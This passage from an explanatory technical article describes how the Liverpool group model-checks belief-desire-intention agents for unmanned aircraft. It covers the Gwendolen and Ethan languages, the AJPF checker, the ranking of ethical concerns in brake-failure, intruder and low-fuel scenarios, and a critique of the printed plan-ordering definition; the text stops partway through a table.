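# Model checking the ethical choices of belief-desire-intention agent programs

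## BDI agents and how a model checker runs them

Some unmanned aircraft and mobile robots leave their high-level decisions to a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a small program organised around beliefs, goals and plans. The agent makes discrete choices in a finite number of distinguishable situations, so a computer can search through everything it might do and test whether a stated requirement always holds, a method called model checking. A group centred on the University of Liverpool has applied model checking to aircraft and robot agents since about 2011, at first to test whether they follow legal rules and later whether they choose well when every option breaks a rule.

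The work grew out of the problem of certifying unmanned aircraft. The maker of a piloted aircraft has to convince a regulator that the machine is safe, but doesn't have to vouch for the pilot, who holds a licence. If software replaces the pilot, the maker has to vouch for the software's decisions too. Under British guidance, unmanned aircraft should meet at least the safety and operational standards of manned ones. Webster, Fisher and colleagues concluded in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that a vital part of certification would be to show that the software decides as a human pilot should.

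A good pilot knows the Rules of the Air, which govern British airspace, and also knows when to depart from them. Two aircraft approaching head-on should each turn right. But if the other aircraft drops its left wing and begins to turn left, turning right makes a collision more likely, so a sensible pilot turns left as well. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) consider it inevitable that an autonomous system will sometimes have to choose whether to obey a rule. Fisher and Dennis's tutorial slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*, describe a grimmer case in which a failing aircraft is certain to crash but retains some control over whether it hits a school, a field full of animals or a road.

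Software that always obeys a rule will sometimes cause the accident the rule exists to prevent. If the software is allowed to break rules, the certifier needs to know before the aircraft flies that the software will do so only to avoid something worse.

### The agent and the autopilot

Nobody can settle that question for the whole aircraft at once, weather and aerodynamics included, but the way engineers tend to divide up the software makes it manageable. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe a common layered design, with hardware at the bottom, continuous controllers above it and an agent on top. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot belongs to the middle layer and can fly to a given destination unaided. The agent acts only when the destination changes or when a fault or other unexpected situation requires a decision. Engineers call this a hybrid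 architecture because it combines discrete decisions with continuous control.

The agent rarely works with raw measurements. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite controller in which the control system handles readings such as a thruster fuel pressure of 65.3. The agent needs to know only whether a thruster is broken, so a separate layer translates the readings into that information. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) presents an inspection robot with the same division, in which one software node, a BDI agent, makes the high-level decisions and other nodes handle the movement.

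Verifying the agent alone is practical because its inputs are mostly yes-or-no facts and its options are few, whereas an aircraft in flight has infinitely many possible physical states. Engineers already have established methods for analysing and testing the controllers. An older approach models decisions and physics together as a hybrid automaton, but the tools for checking these models scale poorly as the decision logic grows, and the model is usually not the program that will run on the aircraft.

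The second reason has to do with what anyone could honestly guarantee. A proof that the aircraft never hits anything would rest on assumptions about wind, sensors and other aircraft, many of them buried inside the model where a certifier would struggle to find them. So Dennis and colleagues change the claim. In place of

□ ¬bad

(at every moment, nothing bad is happening) they check

□ B ¬bad

The property to check is that the agent always *believes* nothing bad is happening. This is much weaker than the claim that nothing bad ever happens, but it is roughly the standard that people apply to one another. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that we count a person's behaviour as safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could. The check separates an agent that knowingly picks a dangerous option from one that does so because its beliefs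 about the world were wrong, which is the distinction that matters when asking about deliberate rule-breaking.

### One turn of the reasoning cycle

The BDI vocabulary goes back to Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. It reached software with the Procedural Reasoning System in 1987 (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*). In a BDI program, a belief is a logical statement, possibly false, in the agent's database. A goal is a desire that the agent is currently pursuing. An intention is a stack of steps the agent has yet to carry out, stored with the event that triggered them.

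The steps come from plans, which the programmer writes in advance. A plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals) and a body. Here is a simplified version of a plan from the aircraft agent of Webster and colleagues, in the style of Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification.

```
+!handle_approaching_object :
   { B normal_flight, B direction(D) }
   <- -direction(D), +direction(right), +object_is_approaching;
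```

The first line is the trigger, which applies when the agent has just taken on the goal of handling an approaching object. The second is the guard, which requires the agent to believe that normal flight is under way and that its current direction is D, a variable that matches any direction. The third line deletes the old direction, records "right" in its place, and records that an object is approaching. The recorded direction stands in for a command to the flight controls.

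When the aircraft's sensor unit reports something ahead, the interpreter (the program that runs Gwendolen code) adds this percept to the agent's beliefs. A new belief counts as an event, and this one sets off a short chain of plans that ends in the goal of handling the object. The interpreter then chooses an intention to work on and collects the applicable plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event and whose guard follows from the current beliefs. The plan above is applicable as long as the agent believes it is in normal flight.

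When several plans qualify, the interpreter must select one. By default, it takes the one the programmer listed first (Dennis, 2017, *Gwendolen Semantics*). Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen, selects by an ethical ranking instead. The interpreter puts the body of the selected plan on top of the intention and executes a single step of it, deleting the old direction. The cycle then repeats with new percepts and messages, and the plan's next step waits for the next turn.

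Sometimes no plan applies to an event. If the event was a new goal, the interpreter marks it as a problem, and the agent may suspend the intention until its beliefs change. If the event was a new belief, the interpreter ignores it, since most changes of belief need no response.

### Searching every run

Model checking covers all of a program's possible inputs, whereas testing tries only some, provided that the program has a finite number of states. Fisher and Dennis explain model checking with a toy program in which a variable *x* starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, chosen at random. While *x* is not 2, the program adds one if it is below 2 and subtracts one if it is above. The requirement is that *x* eventually equals 2.

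A model checker looks for a run on which the requirement fails, here a run on which *x* never equals 2. If *x* starts at 1, the program reaches 2 after one step, so the checker goes back to the random choice and tries the next value. If *x* starts at 2, the requirement is already met, and from 3 the program again needs one step. If *x* starts at 4, the program moves to 3, and the checker can stop there because it has already explored everything that follows from 3. No run fails, so the requirement holds. Without the line that subtracts one, a run that starts at 3 would stay at 3 forever, and the checker would report that loop as a counterexample.

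Most model checkers work on a description of the program in a special modelling language. The widely used checker SPIN takes models written in Promela, and the first significant work on checking BDI programs translated the agent language AgentSpeak into Promela. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) lists inefficiency among that method's limitations. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) objected in *Model checking agent programming languages* that each new agent language needed a new translation, that the work was tedious and error-prone, and that the resulting models were very hard to understand.

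They turned to program model checking, which runs the real code instead of a separate model. They started with Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. Java programs normally run on a virtual machine, a program that carries out their instructions. Java PathFinder replaces this with a modified version that records every point where execution could have gone differently and can rewind to any of them.

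Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adapts the Java PathFinder model checker to agent programs. Together with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), it makes up the MCAPL framework. The AIL supplies Java classes for beliefs, plans, intentions and the stages of a reasoning cycle, which a language designer can use to build an interpreter. Dennis and colleagues needed about two weeks to do this for the existing language GOAL. A Gwendolen program under test runs on an interpreter written in Java, which runs on Java PathFinder's modified virtual machine, which runs on an ordinary one. These layers make checking slow, but AJPF has the advantage of checking the code that the agent will run in operation (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*).

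The framework is still in use, but it depends on an old version of Java. Dennis (2024) warns in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* that users must install Java 8 because the bundled version of Java PathFinder does not work with later versions of Java.

An agent also needs an environment to react to. During a check, a piece of Java code simulates this environment and picks percepts at random when the agent requests them. For example, the search-and-rescue robot in the 2018 paper by Dennis and colleagues moves around a grid looking for someone buried in rubble. Each time the robot looks, it either sees a person or does not. AJPF follows both possibilities, whereas an ordinary run would follow only one.

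On each branch, AJPF runs the agent through one turn of its reasoning cycle, checks the property, and continues. When it reaches a state identical to one it has already visited, or when the run ends, it backtracks to the most recent choice with an unexplored option. The states it compares must leave out anything irrelevant to the agent's behaviour. A turn counter, for example, would make every state look new, so the programmers mark such variables for AJPF to ignore. Even then, the number of branches grows fast, a problem called state-space explosion. Ten independent yes-or-no inputs can open 1,024 branches at a single request for percepts.

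### What a property can express

The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, which has operators for moments in time. AJPF adds operators for agents, four of which are used most often.

| Operator | Written | Holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | `[] f` | *f* holds now and at every later moment of the run | At no point does the aircraft taxi without clearance |
| Eventually | `<> f` | *f* holds now or at some later moment of the run | Sooner or later the rover reaches its goal location |
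| The agent believes | `B(ag, f)` | *f* follows from the belief base of agent *ag* | "Clearance given" is among the aircraft agent's beliefs |
| It is perceptible that | `P(f)` | *f* is a percept that is true in the simulated world | There is a person in the robot's square |

Three further operators cover an agent's goals, its intentions and the last action taken. P can hold before B does, since a person may already be in the robot's square before the robot's next perception step records this as a belief. AJPF's property language cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs.

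The operators combine. For the search robot, Fisher and Dennis give this formula:

```
[] (B(searcher, leave) -> (B(searcher, found) || B(searcher, area_empty)))
```

The arrow means "implies" and the double bar means "or". At every moment of every run, if the robot believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF confirmed this for the robot's program whatever the sensors reported. It also confirmed that, on a grid of nine squares, a robot that never believes it sees a person will eventually believe it has been in every square.

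When a property fails, AJPF returns the run on which it failed as a counterexample. For an "always" property, the counterexample is a finite sequence of states ending in one that violates the formula. For an "eventually" property, it is a run that stops or loops without reaching what the formula requires.

The three-line aircraft plan can supply a small example. Let the property be that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its direction is right:

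```
[] (B(exec, object_is_approaching) -> B(exec, direction(right)))
```

AJPF generally tests a property at the end of each turn of the reasoning cycle, and the plan takes three turns. After the first turn the agent has no recorded direction. After the second it has "right", and after the third it also has the belief about the object. The property holds throughout. If the last two steps were swapped, the agent would end the second turn believing that an object is approaching but with no recorded direction. AJPF would return the run up to that point as a counterexample. The aircraft would hardly be in more danger, since the agent would record "right" one turn later. A developer who receives a counterexample therefore has to work out whether the fault is in the decision or only in how the program records it.

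### The Rules of the Air study

In 2011 Webster and colleagues applied model checking to a BDI agent controlling an aircraft. The Rules of the Air were about 15,000 words long, and much of the wording was vague, so the team chose three rules that were clear enough to formalise. Aircraft approaching head-on with a danger of collision must each turn right. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. The team chose the first two partly because they can conflict.

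They first built a simple version in Promela, with one process for the decision-maker and others for the sensor unit, the navigation manager and air traffic control. SPIN verified each of the three rules in milliseconds. Then they wrote the decision-maker as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. This version also satisfied all three rules, but AJPF took minutes or hours to check each one. The slower approach gave the team a language suited to more complicated decisions and let them write formulas that referred to the agent's beliefs.

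The researchers planted an error in the agent to test whether the method would catch it. The correct agent gives avoidance priority over navigation when both require a turn. In the faulty version, a single plan handles both, so near an aerodrome the aircraft begins turning right to avoid an object and then turns left to follow its route. AJPF found the error when it checked the head-on rule. The run that breaks the rule ends in a state where the agent still believes an object is approaching but no longer believes the aircraft is heading right.

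However, the formula is weaker than the rule. In the plans that the paper prints, the agent itself records the belief that an object is approaching, *after* it has recorded the turn. An agent that ignored its sensor unit would never acquire that belief, so it would pass the check on every run. A formula that started from the sensor's report would be harder to satisfy by accident.

In the last part of the study, Webster and colleagues considered the pilot who turns left. They changed the sensor unit so that it also reported which way the other aircraft intended to go, and added plans for turning left when the other aircraft was turning left. The new agent violated the head-on rule as written, so they also rewrote the property. The new version required a right turn if the other aircraft intended to go right, and similar formulas covered a left turn and an unknown intention. The agent satisfied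 all of them.

The 2011 study included a justified breach of a rule, but its designers had foreseen the breach and written it into both the program and the property. The agent had no general way to weigh an illegal turn against a collision, and AJPF had no general standard for judging the agent's choice, so each further exception would have needed its own plans and formulas.

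## Ranking plans by the ethical rules they break

To handle situations its programmers have not foreseen, an agent needs ethical rules in a form it can reason about and a way to proceed when every option breaks at least one of them. Designers have tried two approaches. In one, a separate module blocks any action that breaks a rule. In the other, the agent ranks its options by the rules they break and takes the least bad one.

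### A veto or a ranking

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology took the first approach with its *ethical governor* for armed unmanned aircraft. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. When a proposed action involves lethal force, the governor turns the available information into logical statements and tests them against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that will probably destroy the target with the least collateral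 damage.

In one simulated mission, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because its constraints protect cultural sites, and the aircraft resumes its mission.

A veto works here because the aircraft can always hold its fire. But an aircraft whose brakes fail on a runway has no harmless default. If a governor vetoed every turn that might cause damage, the aircraft would keep rolling forward, which might be the worst outcome.

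Dennis, Fisher and colleagues still give an argument for strict prohibitions in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which they take from the ethicist Matteo Turilli. People can choose to disregard an ethical rule, but the threat of punishment discourages them. Punishment doesn't deter a machine, so its rules have to stop the action before it happens. Dennis and colleagues keep the check before the action but put it inside the agent, at the point where it selects a plan. They also treat the rules as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when no available plan is more ethical.

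A ranking also helps when rules contradict one another. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an early rule-based governor, written in formal logic, in which even simple contradictions made behaviour hard to guarantee. With a ranking, an agent can resolve a conflict between two rules as long as someone has decided which is worse to break.

An alternative to ranking is to give each outcome a number. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* describes an earlier framework, ν-BDI, in which the agent decides which norms to violate by choosing the plans with the highest utility, assuming that the utilities are known. Dennis and colleagues require only that the rules be ranked by how serious it is to break them. People can probably agree that hitting a person is worse than hitting a runway light more easily than they can agree on how many times worse it is.

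Governors have not disappeared. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes recent ones that combine learned risk assessment with symbolic reasoning about obligations.

### Concerns, contexts and ranks

Dennis and colleagues built their selector into Ethan, a prototype language that extends Gwendolen. They started with four general concerns for a civilian aircraft, listed from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property.

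Rules this general give an agent little to go on, because it also has to know what would count as breaking them. Moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but might injure someone on the ground. Dennis and colleagues therefore replace each general concern (which they call *formal*) with a concrete, or *substantive*, one for each context. In their prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing. They write a substantive concern as

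```
E(c, φ, i)
```

where *c* is the context, φ is an observable outcome that would breach a general concern in that context, and *i* is its rank, a whole number starting at 1. A higher rank means a graver violation. The ranked concerns for a context make up its ethical policy.

In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik connect this scheme with the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought that no absolute moral theory could be developed and instead proposed a set of *prima facie* duties, including fidelity, justice and not injuring others. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives a similar simple ranking, in which killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying.

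Someone has to set the ranks by hand for each scenario, because the agent does not work them out itself. Dennis and colleagues call a substantive policy a refinement of the general one, but their examples do not always keep the general policy's order. The general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. In the two scenarios that involve both, the aircraft's safety ranks last, below runway lights in one and below objects on the ground in the other. That may well be the better judgement, since the owner of an unmanned aircraft shouldn't protect it at other people's expense.

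### When the ordinary plans run out

Most of the time, an Ethan agent runs ordinary plans, as any Gwendolen agent does. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical by default and already verified to follow the Rules of the Air. The agent uses the ranks when no ordinary plan applies, or when it has tried one that does not seem to be working.

Dennis and Slavkovik explain this division. If designers settle the moral questions in advance, they can evaluate the agent's choices while they build it and give assurances about them. In situations they can't predict, the agent has to reason about ethics explicitly. An emergency may also require a planning or learning system to invent new courses of action, and Dennis and Fisher note in their 2018 survey that such systems are hard to verify. Ethan lets one of these systems suggest actions but leaves the choice to the agent, whose program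 AJPF can check.

The developers changed the Gwendolen interpreter to store ethical concerns, each with a rank and a guard that specifies its context. They also made it record every plan it selects, along with the values of the plan's variables and the goal the plan was meant to achieve. Once the agent has used a plan for a goal, it will not select that plan again for the same goal, even if the plan still applies. Otherwise, an agent whose best plan had failed could keep choosing it forever.

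The largest change is to the reasoning cycle. When no untried plan remains for a goal, the interpreter sends an external planner the goal and a list of the concerns that matter in the current context. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating. The interpreter adds them to the plan library and selects the most ethical one. The cycle then continues as usual.

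The agent could have sent its ranking too and let the planner pick the best plan, but Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the policy private. This also helps a certifier, because the comparison of plans stays inside the program under test. The annotations, however, come from outside the program. In the abstract of the 2016 journal article, Dennis and colleagues therefore say that the agent chooses the most ethical *available* plan to the best of its beliefs.

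Dennis and colleagues developed three test scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first, which illustrates the cycle, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead of it. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right.

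The agent has the goal of completing its mission. Its first ordinary plan polls the aircraft's sensors. The next two request a route for take-off and follow it, but their guards require the agent to believe that all is well. A rule in the program makes that belief hold unless the agent believes that the brakes have failed completely. When the agent perceives this failure, it can no longer conclude that all is well, so neither plan applies. It has already polled the sensors, so the first plan doesn't apply either.

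With nothing left to try, the interpreter calls the planner, which returns three plans. One of them, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
+!missionComplete :
   { B brakesCompleteFailure }
   <- enactRoute(turn_left);   [own aircraft, airport hardware]
```

The list in square brackets is the annotation, which tells the agent that a left turn risks damage to the aircraft itself and to the runway lights. In this context, damage to the aircraft has rank 1, a collision with airport hardware rank 2, a collision with people rank 3, and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4. (The printed program has these ranks in reverse.)

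| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left. Continuing straight on would violate only one concern, but it is the gravest of the four.

The planner in this scenario, as in the other two, was a stand-in that Dennis and colleagues wrote with preset answers. Its annotations for turning right omit airport hardware, although there are lights on the right of the runway too. Adding that concern would only make the right turn look worse, so the choice would stay the same. But the ranking can't correct for something the planner fails to detect. If the planner had missed the person, it would have annotated the right turn with rank 1 alone, and the agent would have turned right.

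### The plan order

The choice between plans is easy when their worst risks differ, as they do on the runway. Dennis and colleagues also need to rank plans that share their worst violation. They favour plans that violate the fewest concerns "both in number and in gravity", and they define an order for cases where these two criteria conflict.

Let S1 be the set of concerns that plan p1 violates, and S2 the set that plan p2 violates. According to the printed definition, p1 is more ethical than p2 if at least one of two conditions holds:

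1. S2 contains a concern whose rank is higher than the rank of every concern in S2.
2. For some rank *i*, S1 contains fewer concerns of rank *i* than S2 does, and for each concern in S1 with a higher rank *k*, S2 contains exactly one concern of rank *k*.

If neither condition makes one plan better than the other, the two are equally ethical.

The first condition must contain a misprint. No concern in S2 can outrank every concern in S2, because it would have to outrank itself. The condition makes sense if the second "S2" should be "S1". It is then met when p2 violates a more serious concern than any that p1 violates, which is why turning left is preferred to continuing straight on.

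The misprint changes nothing, because the second condition covers the same cases. If *i* is the rank of the gravest concern that p2 violates, and p1 violates nothing that grave, then p1 violates fewer concerns of rank *i* than p2 does. Neither plan violates any concern of a higher rank, so the second condition holds by itself.

When every concern has its own rank, this condition amounts to comparing two plans one concern at a time, starting with the gravest. If only one plan violates that concern, the other plan is better. If both or neither violate it, the comparison moves to the next gravest concern. Two plans tie only if they violate exactly the same concerns.

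The words "exactly one" in the second condition give wrong answers when two concerns share a rank. Ethan allows shared ranks, and the intruder scenario includes a pair of concerns with the same rank. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) also defines a policy as an order in which two violations may be equally unethical.

Suppose a policy gives rank 3 both to hitting people and to hitting livestock, and rank 2 to hitting airport hardware. Plan A risks hitting people and livestock, and plan B risks hitting people and hardware. B should count as more ethical, since both plans endanger people and hardware matters less than livestock. At rank 3, B has one concern and A has two, so the definition does make B more ethical than A. But at rank 2, A has no concerns and B has one. Each of A's two rank-3 concerns has exactly one counterpart of that rank in B, namely people,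 so the definition also makes A more ethical than B.

The definition can also produce a false tie. Suppose two plans violate the same two rank-2 concerns, and one of them also violates a rank-1 concern, which makes it plainly worse. For each rank-2 concern the better plan violates, the second condition requires the other plan to violate exactly one concern of that rank. The other plan violates two, so the condition fails and the plans come out equal.

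Requiring the *same number* of concerns at every higher rank fixes this. The agent would then compare the number of violations at each rank, starting with the most serious, and prefer the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where the numbers differ. This also makes the first condition unnecessary.

Dennis and Slavkovik summarise the order differently. They say Ethan prefers the plan that violates lower-priority concerns and, if two plans violate concerns of the same priority, the one that violates fewer. If "the same priority" refers to the highest-priority concern each plan violates, this is a different rule, as the second row below shows.

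| Ranks violated by the two plans | Better plan under the printed definition | Better plan when counting from the gravest rank | Better plan when comparing the worst rank, then the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 or 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 4, 3 or 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 3 |
| 3, 3 or 3, 2 | Each beats the other | 3, 2 | Tie |
| 2, 2 or 2, 2, 1 | Tie | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The first row comes from the low-fuel scenario, where all three rules agree. None of the three aircraft scenarios would show which rule the program follows. The version in Dennis's slides ignores the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst of those that remain, using the number of violations to break ties. It gives the same result as the third column on the second row, and also on the third row if the two plans share a rank-3 concern, as A and B do.

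All these versions leave out much that a person would consider. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Hitting someone at walking pace counts the same as hitting them at take-off speed, and hitting one person counts the same as hitting fifty. The versions also leave out probability, because the planner lists every concern that a plan *risks* violating. No amount of lesser damage can outweigh a single graver concern, so if turning right carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of touching the staff member, and turning left was certain to wreck the aircraft and a row of lights, the agent would still turn left.

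A programmer can partly avoid this by splitting one concern into several. "Do not collide with people" and "do not collide with a manned aircraft" both protect human life, and the aircraft rule might rank higher because of the number of people aboard. Hitting a crowd could likewise have its own rank above hitting one person. But each such distinction adds another concern to the policy, and the planner has to be able to recognise it.

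Other systems do use degrees. GenEth, which learns from the judgements of professional ethicists, scores each option on features such as privacy and patient safety, then compares the differences between the scores, so the size of a difference can affect the decision. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also belongs to work that bases ethical decisions on risk. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand how far ethical features need labels for severity and uncertainty.

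Leaving these things out makes the decision easier to check, because the annotations stay yes-or-no facts like the agent's other inputs. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the developer would have to divide that range into bands before checking.

### An intruder that copies every turn

In the second scenario, the unmanned aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on and fails to take the expected evasive action. The other aircraft's pilot might be malicious or just badly trained. The agent's detection sensor reports the intruder, and the agent changes its flight phase from cruising to emergency avoidance, where a different ethical policy applies.

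The agent has one ordinary plan for this phase, which obeys the Rules of the Air. Under this plan, the agent requests a route that turns right, follows it, and waits for a set time to see whether the danger has passed. The intruder is still approaching when the time is up. The agent is not allowed to use the same plan again for this goal, so it calls the planner.

The policy for this phase ranks violations of two legal rules on the same scale as the physical dangers. Breaking either the turn-right rule or the 500-foot low-flying rule has rank 2. A collision with objects on the ground has rank 3, and a collision with another aircraft has rank 4.

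| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule | 2 |
| Make an emergency landing | Low-flying rule, objects on the ground, other aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |
| Return to base | Other aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left, breaking the law to avoid a collision, but the intruder matches this turn too. The two remaining plans, an emergency landing and a return to base, both risk a collision with an aircraft, so the agent compares the rules they break at the next rank down. The emergency landing also endangers objects on the ground, so the agent returns to base. The sensor then stops reporting the intruder, and the agent resumes cruising.

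Two concerns share a rank here, but it is the lowest in the policy, so the faulty definition does no harm. The definition gives wrong answers only when the plans also differ at a rank below the shared one.

Unlike in the 2011 study, the planner suggests the left turn, and the agent accepts it because breaking a traffic rule ranks as less serious than hitting an aircraft. The same ranking would cover other illegal manoeuvres without new code in the agent, if the planner could suggest and correctly annotate them.

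The Ethan agent would still do worse than the sensible pilot who sees the other aircraft begin to turn left. The guard on its ordinary plan checks only whether the agent is in the avoidance phase and has no route yet, not which way the intruder is turning. The agent would therefore turn right first and consult its ethical policy only after waiting to see that the turn had failed. A programmer could fix this with a stricter guard, but would again have to foresee the situation.

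The agent may also run out of time, because it finds out that a plan has failed by trying it and waiting. Two aircraft flying towards each other may not have time for three attempts. The plan order does not account for how long a plan takes or what the agent can still do if it fails. The rule against repetition can also be too strict. If the left turn failed only because the intruder happened to copy it, the agent could not try it again for the same goal, even after the intruder had stopped copying.

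This is the scenario on which Dennis and colleagues went on to check formulas about the agent's choices.

### Landing without fuel

In the third scenario, the fuel system warns the agent that fuel is low, and the agent can't find a safe place to land. The planner suggests three unsafe places.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, low-flying rule, own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
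| Field with people in it | People, low-flying rule | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure, low-flying rule | 4, 2 |

The agent first rules out the field with people because it is the only site that risks a rank-5 violation, even though the power-line field would violate twice as many concerns. Both remaining sites, the power-line field and the road, endanger critical infrastructure. The power-line field also endangers objects on the ground, a rank-3 violation, so the agent lands on the road.

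The result depends on how specifically the planner describes the risks. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher revisit this scenario, replacing the five specific concerns with the four general ones and adding an empty field that violates nothing. The power-line field and the road now have the same annotation, damage to property. The agent still ranks the empty field best and the field with people worst, but it has no basis for preferring the road to the power-line field.

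The low-fuel case also distinguishes Ethan's policy from an older, similar-looking idea in the logic of obligation, the *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which Roderick Chisholm discussed in 1963. This is a duty that applies only once someone has breached another duty. For example, a driver must not hit a parked car, but a driver who has hit one must leave a name and address.

Dennis and colleagues point out that Ethan's concerns are all in force at once. The concern about objects on the ground applies from the start, not only after the agent endangers critical infrastructure. The agent can therefore compare two plans that both violate rank 4 by looking at what else they violate. However, a ranking does not naturally represent a duty that arises from breaking a rule. If landing on a public road created a duty to warn approaching drivers, the programmer would have to supply it separately, perhaps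 as an ordinary plan that the landing triggers.

### When contexts overlap

In all three scenarios, the aircraft is in one context at a time, and the designers know every context in advance. Neither is guaranteed in practice. An aircraft might meet an intruder while landing, and two policies would then apply at once.

Suppose the landing policy gives rank 1 to damaging the aircraft and rank 2 to hitting runway lights, while the avoidance policy gives rank 1 to damaging the aircraft and rank 2 to breaking the low-flying rule. A rank only places a concern within its own policy, so ranks from different policies aren't comparable. If one plan would hit the lights and another would break the low-flying rule, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Comparing the numbers would produce a tie, even though nobody had judged the two violations to be equally bad.

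Some plans can still be compared, such as one that damages only the aircraft and one that hits only the lights. The first is better, because the landing policy ranks both outcomes. But Ethan's selection procedure requires every pair of plans to be comparable, and some pairs no longer are. Dennis and colleagues write that the plan order would need to be extended to handle missing comparisons. It would also need to handle conflicts, such as two contexts that rank the same pair of concerns in opposite ways.

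In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues present a later system, Juno, that deals with part of the problem. Juno is an agent that can reason with several ethical theories and keeps a default set of values. Each context has a guard formula and a list of changes to those values. In their smart-home example, being able to see is worth 10 by default and 0 at night. When several contexts apply, Juno makes all their changes one after another. The designers require that if two contexts can apply at once and both set the same value, they set it to the same number.

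This rule prevents conflicts by excluding policies that contain them, and the authors leave the handling of genuine conflicts to future work. When Juno reasons with utilities, it also avoids the problem of the two unrelated 2s, since utilities from different contexts lie on a common scale. However, someone has to supply the utilities, which Ethan avoided by using ranks.

Contexts that the designers never anticipated are harder still. Nallur objects that the method is unsuitable for unconstrained environments because it assumes a single context that someone has foreseen and "only one possible plan that could apply". He is mistaken about the plans, since Ethan is designed to choose among several and has three in each scenario. His point about context is largely right, and Dennis and colleagues had themselves listed as limitations the assumptions that there is only one context and that it has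 been foreseen.

They propose to represent each context as a separate agent. On entering an unfamiliar context, the aircraft would send this agent its general concerns and receive a list of the concrete outcomes that would breach them there. The aircraft would not share its ranking. The two agents would need shared definitions of "harm" and "damage", and someone would have to build and maintain an agent for every place the aircraft might go. The 2021 paper on Juno notes that Ethan's designers expected an external agent to supply the ranking for each context but did not explain how.

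## Writing the properties to be checked

To check whether an Ethan agent chose well, AJPF needs a formula that compares the plan the agent selected with the plans it rejected. Such a formula is awkward to write because AJPF tests formulas along one run at a time, and the rejected plans are not carried out on that run. The property language also has no operator for ethical concerns.

### Making the choice visible

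Dennis and colleagues got round both problems by making the Ethan interpreter record its deliberations as beliefs, which AJPF can already test. While the agent runs, the interpreter adds four kinds of belief:

- `applicable(P)`: plan P currently applies.
- `already_tried(P)`: the agent has already used P for this goal.
- `ethics_of(P, C)`: P risks violating concern C.
- `concern(C)`: the plan the agent has just selected risks violating C.

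A few belief rules then let the agent draw conclusions from these records. The main ones, lightly simplified, are:

```
others_violate(L) :- ~ untried_plan_not_violates(L)
untried_plan_not_violates(L) :- untried_plan(P), ~ an_ethic_in(P, L)
untried_plan(P) :- applicable(P), ~ already_tried(P)
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `~` means that the agent cannot derive what follows. L is a list of concerns. The second rule succeeds when some untried plan avoids every concern in L, and the first rule succeeds when there is no such plan. So `others_violate(L)` is true when every untried plan risks at least one concern in L. It is also true for any list when no untried plans remain.

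With this rule, Dennis and colleagues wrote four formulas for the scenario in which an intruder copies the aircraft's turns. Here they are with the concerns spelled out:

```
[] (B(ua, concern(right_rule))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([right_rule, low_rule, objects, aircraft])))
[] (B(ua, concern(low_rule))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([low_rule, objects, aircraft])))
[] (B(ua, concern(objects))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([objects, aircraft])))
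[] (B(ua, concern(aircraft))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([aircraft])))
```

In words:

| If the selected plan risks... | ...then every untried plan must risk at least one of these |
|---|---|
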